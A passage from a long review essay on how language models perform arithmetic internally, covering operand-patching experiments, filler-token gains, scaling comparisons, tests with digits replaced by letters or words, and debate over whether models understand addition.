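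The study generally reads 25 evenly spaced layers in every model, so having more layers does not usually give a model more chances to succeed. A more serious problem is that the task requires the model to follow an unusual instruction as well as calculate. A larger model might be no better than a smaller one at working out 3² − 2, but better at doing so while writing about a painting. It might also encode the result in a form that the lens can read more easily. Asking each model for the answer directly would help separate calculation from multitasking.

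The study also measured how models of different sizes use unstated concepts. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, the model has to infer that the animal is a spider. Swapping the lens directions for spider and ant changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps gave the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

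This is close to the comparison we want, except that the swapped items were facts rather than operands. If each prompt supplied one trial, 54% and 70% correspond to 27 and 35 successes, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Anthropic doesn't publish the models' parameter counts, so we can't say how much larger Sonnet is than Haiku.

### Mathematics without written steps

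Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has measured how well successive models solve a set of mathematics problems when they must answer immediately. He reports a 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to solve problems that a model gets right half the time. He puts it at 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimates that it has doubled about every nine months.

The human times in this measurement are a model's estimates, not timings of people. If the model overestimated all the times by the same factor, the 3.5 minutes would be too high but the doubling time would still be right. If it overestimated more on harder problems, the doubling time would be wrong too. For example, if the estimates grow as the true time to the power of 1.2, the true horizon would double every 10.8 months instead of every nine.

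Greenblatt also found that some recent models do better when the prompt repeats the problem or adds filler tokens before the answer. Repetition may help with a sum because, in the second copy of "36 + 59", information about both numbers is already available at the position of 36, so the model can start combining them before it reaches 59 again.

### How filler came to help

In the first tests of filler, as Brauer and colleagues recount, Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that commercial models gained nothing when a row of full stops replaced their written reasoning. Pfau and colleagues then showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training on tasks whose steps can run in parallel. Goyal and colleagues got gains from special pause tokens when they used them throughout pre-training, and mixed results when they added them only in fine-tuning.

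Greenblatt, by contrast, tested models that nobody had trained to use filler. With 300 counting tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts rose from 18% to 34%. Brauer and colleagues later found gains in open models, including on the sums of recalled numbers described earlier. They also tested Kimi K2.5, a newer version of Kimi K2 trained to reason, with its written reasoning switched off. Filler raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on sums of two atomic numbers and from 31% to 46% on chained equations. When asked to produce the filler itself, Kimi K2.5 did so in 71% of attempts, and producing 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 39.2%.

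*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code. Filler raised many models' accuracy, by up to 13 percentage points, but the effect depended on the task and the kind of filler. In Qwen3-235B, all 17 kinds of filler helped with counting variables and none helped with nested arithmetic, where the model rarely succeeded anyway. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of multiplications right without filler, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when the filler was a list of animals or fruits, because it stopped giving short answers.

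The same effect can raise accuracy by very different amounts depending on the model's starting accuracy. If filler multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.65 in every model, accuracy would rise from 1% to only 1.6%, from 50% to 62%, and from 95% to 97%. An older model might therefore show no measurable gain because the problems were too hard for it, so this history may not reflect a new internal ability in large models.

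There is also evidence of the opposite trend. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that, on multiple-choice questions, smaller open models gained more from filler characters such as spaces and full stops than Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did. The task isn't arithmetic, but the result makes it hard to claim that filler helps only above a certain model size.

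A gain from filler tokens also doesn't always mean that the model used them to calculate. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler in Qwen3-235B from receiving any information about the question, the filler still improved the model's multiplication if the prompt contained no solved examples. The filler positions couldn't have done any work on that particular problem, so the tokens must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention. In DeepSeek V3, by contrast, the cache transplants showed that the filler positions carry information about the question.

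### Model generations and parameter counts

Greenblatt's nine-month doubling time describes progress over time, which may come from more parameters, but also from more mathematics in the training data or different training afterward. For example, Kimi K2.5 scored about 12 points higher than K2 on sums of two atomic numbers without filler, though on a smaller test. Training in reasoning could explain such a gain even if the network had stayed the same size.

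Parameter count is an ambiguous measure of size for many recent models, because they use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek V3 activates about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 about 32 billion of its trillion, so Kimi has more parameters in total but does less computation on each token. Kimi does better than DeepSeek on sums of two atomic numbers but worse on chained equations, where it got 18.4% right without filler and DeepSeek got 31.1%.

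More parameters don't always mean more layers. Kimi K2 has about 60 layers, while Qwen3-235B has 94 with less than a quarter of the parameters. The number of layers matters when a model does a sum without writing out the steps, because each intermediate result has to appear in a later layer than the one before it. Extra layers could allow more steps, and extra width could make each step more reliable. A study that reports only total parameters can't separate these effects.

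### The experiment that would answer the question

The cleanest test would apply the same operand intervention to models that differ only in size. The models would share a tokenizer and be trained on the same text in the same order, with several training runs at each size to show how much results vary by chance. Two sets of models would be better still, one varying in depth and the other in width.

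*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) follows circuits through EleutherAI's Pythia models of several sizes, each with 154 checkpoints saved over 300 billion tokens of training. It finds that abilities tend to emerge after about the same number of tokens at every size, though its tasks don't include addition. Researchers could use checkpoints like these to study addition by comparing a small and a large model after the same amount of text, and again at points where they add equally well. Any difference that remains at equal accuracy is not just a result of the larger model being better at addition.

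A study of how addition changes with model size should start with sums that every model can often solve, or train a new family of models on text with more arithmetic. Even Pythia-6.9B fails at most additions with operands up to 300, and the smaller versions would probably do no better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) shows why low accuracy matters, using five Pythia sizes on a different task. The four larger models were at least 92.9% accurate, but the 70-million-parameter model was only 30–67% accurate, and several of its internal measurements also differed. It is hard to tell whether those measurements differed because the model is small or because it often failed at the task.

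For each model, the researchers would record three scores on operands that they had not used to fit the probes or the patch:

1. **Encoding:** how often a probe recovers the first operand at the position where the model combines the two numbers.
2. **Use:** how often replacing that encoded operand gives the predicted new sum.
3. **Accuracy:** how often the unmodified model gets every digit right.

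The score for use needs a restriction. Take the earlier example, in which a patch from "31 + 52" into "23 + 45" should give 31 + 45 = 76. A small model that can't add 31 and 45 would fail this test even if it used the encoded 31. The researchers should therefore calculate

$$\text{use} = \frac{\text{patches that give } a' + b}{\text{patches for which the model normally solves } a+b,\ a'+b' \text{ and } a'+b}$$

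where *a* and *b* are the operands in the base prompt, and *a′* and *b′* those in the source prompt. They should also report the results for all pairs, because this restriction leaves mainly easy sums for the weaker models. Copied totals again need a separate count.

A larger model also has longer vectors, which give distributed alignment search more directions to choose from. The score for use may therefore rise with size only because the search has become more powerful. As a control, the researchers could run the same search with randomly assigned target answers. If that search also succeeds more often in larger models, the raw scores aren't comparable across sizes.

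The combinations of scores would then point to different explanations:

| As size increases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Encoding and use stay high, accuracy rises | The same computation becomes more reliable |
| Encoding, use and accuracy all rise | Small models lack a clean encoding of the operand |
| Encoding stays high, use and accuracy rise | Small models rely more on recall or on shortcuts that bypass the encoded operand |
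| Encoding stays high, use falls, accuracy rises | Larger models use another route, or the patch misses part of the mechanism |

Even the first row wouldn't prove that the method is the same, since a lookup table and a general procedure can both use encoded operands. The researchers would still have to check whether the patch works equally well on sums absent from the training text, and whether the same kind of neurons produce the total. They could then repeat the test with an operand that the prompt doesn't state but even a small model can recall, such as the number of days in a week.

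No study seems to have run this experiment on addition. Baeumel and colleagues come close with two sizes of Llama 3, but they patched neurons for a column of the sum rather than an encoded operand. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* leaves model size to future work and reports finding no valid causal intervention on carries, while noting that one may still exist. Similarly, a low score for use at any one size might mean only that the method failed to find an operand that the model does use.

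## What scaling results show about mathematical understanding

Suppose someone ran that experiment and found that larger models use encoded operands more reliably. People could still disagree about whether those models understand addition, because they use the word for at least four abilities that need not go together:

| What the model can do | Evidence that would count | Does higher accuracy at larger sizes supply it? |
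|---|---|---|
| Give reliable answers | Few errors on a broad sample of sums | Yes, for the kinds of sum in the test |
| Extend a rule to new cases | Right answers on sums it can't have stored, and predicted new sums after patches | Partly |
| Explain the rule correctly | An explanation that matches what the model does | No |
| Use addition flexibly | Right answers when the notation, wording or setting changes | Only if the test changes them |

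GPT-3's improvement on two-digit sums is direct evidence of reliability, but only weak evidence that it learned a general rule for addition, whether the improvement was smooth or sudden. Accuracy on long sums is better evidence, but a model can get many of them right without using the same method for all of them. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested Gemma 2 2B on numbers of up to nine digits. The study expected a model that adds well to have learned general rules, but concluded that Gemma 2 2B had not.

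### The same sums in unfamiliar symbols

Another way to test whether a model has learned a rule is to keep the arithmetic and change the digits. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits with letters, so that 1996 + 126 became "dcce + dae". (The first author is not the Yan who wrote *Addition in Four Movements*.) The prompt listed the sum of every pair of letters, explained how to add column by column and carry, and gave two worked examples. The models could write out their steps. A model that can follow the school method therefore has all the information it needs to solve these problems, even if it has never seen this notation.

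The operands had up to 20 digits. These are some of the results, out of more than 30 models:

| Model | Right with digits | Right with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 53.2% | 11.0% |
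| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |

(The paper's abstract puts the scores with letters at 7.5% or less, but that is Claude's score, and several models beat it.)

Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Llama's accuracy by 29 percentage points with digits but only 2 with letters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to write long chains of reasoning scored four times as high with letters as the ordinary 70-billion-parameter model, although it did worse with digits. So accuracy on ordinary sums is a poor guide to whether a model can apply the same rule in a new notation.

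The results don't fully support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that the models add by matching patterns and haven't grasped the rule. Exact-match scores understate a model's skill on long sums, since a model that got 81% of columns right would solve only about 8% of twelve-digit sums. Tokenizers also merge common strings of letters, so a model may have to work out which letters "dcce" contains before it can add them.

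Tokenization can't be the whole explanation, though. In another test on Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers kept the ordinary digits but gave them new values, so the tokens stayed the same. The model got 1.3% right on numbers of one to three digits, compared with 55.4% when the symbols were letters. The digits' usual values apparently interfered with the new ones. People have similar but milder trouble naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

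Nobody seems to have repeated the test with models released in 2026. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 14.2% with letters and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.0%, so the low scores in the table may be a poor guide to how current models would perform.

### When the symbols spell a question

De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, used words as digits. In one prompt, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8 and "France" for the plus sign, and the sum 34825 + 6071 came out as "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The model should answer 40896, in digits or in the new symbols. Other versions used meaningless strings, unrelated words, or words that formed a statement. The table gives the share of right answers:

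| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Words that form a statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Words that request a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Words that ask a one-word question | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

The top row and the previous experiment tested different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. In the top row, the prompt gave the digit that each string stood for, so a model could translate the sum back into digits and add as usual. The numbers also had only three to five digits, with a space between symbols. A high score therefore shows that the model can translate the strings and add ordinary digits.

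The results in the lower rows are harder to dismiss. GPT-4o always attempted the calculation and never gave an answer like "Paris", but it still got most of these sums wrong when the symbols spelled out a question. R1 answered the question itself 10% of the time. De Leeuw and colleagues see this as further evidence that language models don't reason and only imitate reasoning steps from their training. But o1 got at least 94% right in every version, which is hard to reconcile with that view. The experiment also can't distinguish translation errors from addition errors, and each figure comes from only five different sums, with ten attempts at each.

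### Reversing the operands

Anyone who understands addition knows that 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 have the same answer. Yan and colleagues therefore gave the models 50,000 pairs of sums that differed only in the order of the numbers, and counted how often a model solved one sum but not the other. With random sampling turned off, this happened in 15% of pairs for Qwen2.5 7B and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Ordinary mistakes would produce those figures. Qwen2.5 7B gets 83% of sums right. If its errors on the two orders were independent, it would get the first right and the second wrong in about 14% of pairs (0.83 × 0.17). A child who has learned that order doesn't matter can also get one version right and the other wrong.

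The researchers found stronger evidence with a stricter count. With sampling on, they counted the pairs that the model added correctly in all ten attempts in one order and incorrectly in all ten in the other. Random errors would almost never produce this pattern, but Llama 3.3 70B showed it on 1,771 pairs, so the order of the operands systematically affects how it adds.

Llama 3.1 had 6 such pairs at 8 billion parameters and 253 at 70 billion. The increase may not mean that the larger model is worse, because a pair counts only if the model gets a sum right ten times out of ten, and the smaller model does that less often. In the Qwen2.5 family, where the small model is already fairly accurate, the count fell from 151 in the small model to 25 in the larger one.

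A model can also learn that the order of operands doesn't matter even if it hasn't learned to add. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on expressions with a handful of abstract elements. After 10,000 to 20,000 examples, the models recognized reordered expressions in new cases with over 99% accuracy, and they did no better with "+" than with an invented operator. Passing a test of this property is therefore weak evidence that a model can calculate. A model may also fail such a test through ordinary slips, which are weak evidence that it doesn't know the property.

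### Explaining the rule

Claude 3.5 Haiku described its own method incorrectly, which shows that a model can state the addition rule taught in school without following it. Accuracy doesn't show whether an explanation describes how the model works, and a larger model may just have learned to explain better.

Explaining and doing are more closely connected in people. *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) cites a 1989 study by Chi and colleagues in which students who related the steps of a solution to principles gained knowledge they could use on later problems. When Yan and colleagues asked models to explain addition before doing it, the explanation made little difference. Qwen2.5 7B scored 72.1% for handling carries when it explained first and 74.5% when it didn't. When the prompt laid out the rule, the score fell by about 29 percentage points on average.

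These scores warrant some caution because another model, Phi-4, judged whether each solution handled columns and carries correctly. Phi-4 gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82% for adding columns, even though Claude got 99.8% of the same sums right. It may have marked down solutions without written-out columns.

If a model can't explain how it adds, that shouldn't count heavily against it either. *Early Epistemic Settlement* describes a writer who rejects a misleading change to her sentence but can't say what is wrong with it. She has a tacit grasp of the point. Similarly, many people can add quickly in their heads but would struggle to describe how.

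### From digits to words

Flexible use is where extra size seems to help most clearly. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested models on short calculations such as 2 * 1 + 3, written in digits and in words:

| Qwen3 model | Digits | Number words |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 82.2% | 45.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.0% | 60.0% |
| 8 billion | 90.8% | 77.2% |

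Between 4 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy with digits stayed about the same while accuracy with words rose by 17 points, so a test using only digits would have missed the improvement.

Kisako and colleagues mainly asked whether models use the same internal connections for arithmetic and grammar. For each task, they estimated how much each connection between components affects the answer and kept the top 2.5%. They checked whether the connections selected for one task were enough to do another. The tasks included calculation, writing a formula out in words, and choosing between "is" and "are".

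In five models, calculations in digits and in words relied on similar connections. Spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" relied on different connections from calculating it, so the connections used depended on the task and not just on the symbols in the prompt. Arithmetic and grammar relied on largely separate connections. Similarly, some patients whose grammar is severely damaged by aphasia can still do arithmetic.

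This makes it less plausible that a model adds with the same connections it uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. But the separate connections for addition don't necessarily contain a rule, because they could hold memorized results instead. The connections for deciding which part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first did not overlap well with those for calculation, so Kisako and colleagues suspect that models may compute several terms at once instead of working through the expression step by step, as taught in school.

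Flexible use also requires picking out the aspect of a number that matters for the task. Marjieh and colleagues told models the concentration of a test tube and asked which of two others was closer to it. If the target is 331, 357 is closer in value, but 231 looks more similar because only one digit differs. The models sometimes chose wrongly because they tended to treat numbers as strings. Telling a model that the symbols were integers made its similarity ratings depend more on numerical value, but didn't remove the influence of string similarity.

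### A mechanism as a kind of understanding

Some philosophers would judge understanding more by a network's mechanism than by its test scores. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz argue that a network has a kind of understanding they call principled when it stops relying on separate facts and uses a mechanism that connects them. A network that adds numbers by representing them as positions on circles would qualify, unlike a table of stored sums.

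The clearest example of a model learning a general algorithm is a small network trained on modular addition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes how such a network first memorizes its training examples, then develops a general algorithm, and finally discards the memorized answers. The best candidate for a general algorithm in a large language model is the shared addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, because the model uses it for ordinary sums as well as for adding months and hours.

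Juan and colleagues provide another example in Gemma4-12B. They fitted one mapping between the model's encodings for text and images, and another between those for addition and subtraction. By chaining the two, they could transfer an edit from typed additions to pictures of subtractions, for example. The transferred edits worked 80% as well as edits using directions learned for the new task, compared with 81% for a mapping fitted directly between the two tasks. The chained mappings would be unlikely to work this well if the model had only stored a collection of unrelated answers.

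A pocket calculator has a causal mechanism that adds any two numbers, but few people would say that it understands addition. Someone who thinks a language model does understand addition can reply that understanding depends on what the mechanism is connected to. The calculator can't use 14 to work out that six months after August is February, or identify a question about cookies as an addition problem. This reply is convincing, but it implies that a mechanism for addition isn't enough for understanding. The model also has to use the mechanism when a problem requires it, and interpretability research has explained this part of the process least.

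Similar encodings in many models would not be enough to show that the models understand mathematics. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems. In science, common sense and truthfulness, the models' activations were more alike on problems that most of them failed. Mathematics was the exception, with activations more alike on problems that most models solved. Similarity was 0.89 on those problems and 0.76 on the ones that most failed, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. The pattern also held when the comparison included models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

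Usama and Chang suggest, roughly, that models which succeed at mathematics converge on the right method because arithmetic allows few correct algorithms. They say that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs separate testing. Their controls give another reason for caution. Untrained networks with random weights were more alike (0.86) than trained ones (0.61), so similar activations can come from similar architecture.

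They also argue that models share information without using it. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time on other models, and deleting the directions it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. This result has limited relevance to addition. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 63%, so the models shared little of this information. A model also has to represent the operands to add them, but it can answer correctly without representing that its answer is right.

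### Tests designed for people

A sceptic can accept all the test scores and still deny that they show what the same scores would show about a person. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) makes this argument about tests designed for humans. A teacher can check whether a pupil understands carrying with perhaps ten sums, but only because pupils who don't understand it go wrong in a few familiar ways that those sums catch. If a model can misunderstand carrying in ways that no pupil would, it may get the same ten sums right and still have an incoherent concept of carrying.

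Addition offers some support for this. A pupil who reliably added 20-digit numbers could presumably also add with ten new symbols in place of the digits, given a table matching them, at least for short sums, so a teacher wouldn't bother to test it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got nearly every ordinary sum right but failed more than 90% of sums written with letters instead of digits.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) goes further and argues that a right answer is no evidence that a model applied a rule. It cites experiments with visual puzzles in which models produced the right final grid but failed the intermediate steps that should have led to it. On this view, a model that places Paris in Europe may only have stored the relative positions of Paris, France and Europe, and could not place a city it had never stored.

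For addition, this claim is too strong, because accuracy on long sums is evidence against stored answers. A model that fails the expected intermediate steps may also still follow a rule that uses other steps. Haiku, for example, reaches 95 without any visible carrying. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026) illustrates the general point with two imaginary learners. Both start with counting and end up able to multiply, but one learns addition before spatial arrays and the other learns arrays first.

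If passing a human test is weaker evidence about a model's understanding than about a pupil's, then so is failing one. A pupil who read the instructions but couldn't add numbers written with letters in place of digits would probably not understand place value, but a model might fail because of how its tokenizer splits the letters. Changed-form tests therefore need controls, such as spaces between the symbols.

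### Whether the word is needed

Some people think the debate would lose nothing by dropping the word "understanding". Once we have said which sums a model gets right, in which notations, by what mechanism and with what errors, there may be no further fact about whether it understands. Two researchers could agree on every experiment described so far and still disagree about whether the model understands, which suggests that they disagree about how to use the word.

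Saying that someone understands addition lets us predict things we haven't tested. If you hear that a colleague understands addition, you expect her to cope with longer numbers, a word problem and an unfamiliar currency. This works because these abilities usually come together in educated adults. But a language model that adds reliably in digits may not do so in letters, and one that explains a procedure correctly may not use it. Saying that a larger model understands addition better may therefore lead readers to expect abilities that nobody has tested.

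That favours describing the abilities separately, but a list of abilities covers only what someone has tested. Knowing the mechanism helps us predict how the model will do on untested sums. For example, a model that looks ahead by one column will tend to fail when the digits in the next column add up to 9.

### Mental arithmetic and research mathematics

Ni notes that models approach human performance on Olympiad-level mathematics, yet some claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Models have since begun to contribute to research mathematics. One could easily argue that a system that can prove theorems must understand addition, or that a system that can't add reliably can't understand its own proofs.

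A model's ability to solve research problems can't safely be inferred from its ability to add, or the reverse, because the tests measure different things. Most experiments on addition make the model answer without writing out intermediate steps. A system working on a research problem can write thousands of tokens, run programs, try many approaches and sometimes check its proof with software. A valid proof is good evidence that the whole system can construct one, but almost no evidence about whether the network can add two 20-digit numbers unaided, since few proofs require that.

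Errors in mental arithmetic are equally weak evidence about the proofs. A mathematician who can't add two 20-digit numbers in her head can still understand number theory, and we would let her use paper. A model's closest equivalent to paper is its written chain of thought, and using it, Gemini 2.5 Pro got half of its sums right at 344 digits. A person who made one mistake in every 500 columns would do about as well.

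Judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9 is a more worrying error, because the comparison takes hardly any working and writing out the steps wouldn't help much. The error may come from software versions and chapter numbers, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Models learn from text that uses both this convention and the decimal one. A model that applies the wrong convention has failed to use its knowledge flexibly, but it may still be able to compare quantities.

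People rely on shortcuts too. Most adults remember the answer to 6 + 9, and many would work out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1. Ni draws on research by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who describes human number sense as an approximate feeling for size combined with exact procedures on symbols. Haiku's rough route and last-digit route look a little like this, though people have the approximate sense in infancy, long before they learn numerals. People who use shortcuts can still understand addition, so a model's use of shortcuts is no reason to deny that the model understands it.

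People and models differ more in what they do when shortcuts fail. Someone who is unsure about 256 + 347 can write it down, add from the right and check the result by subtracting. Models trained to write out long reasoning can do something similar, and on sums in letters this training raised accuracy more than extra parameters did. If that pattern holds in newer models, the ability to fall back on a rule will depend less on a model's size than on whether it has learned to work through the problem.
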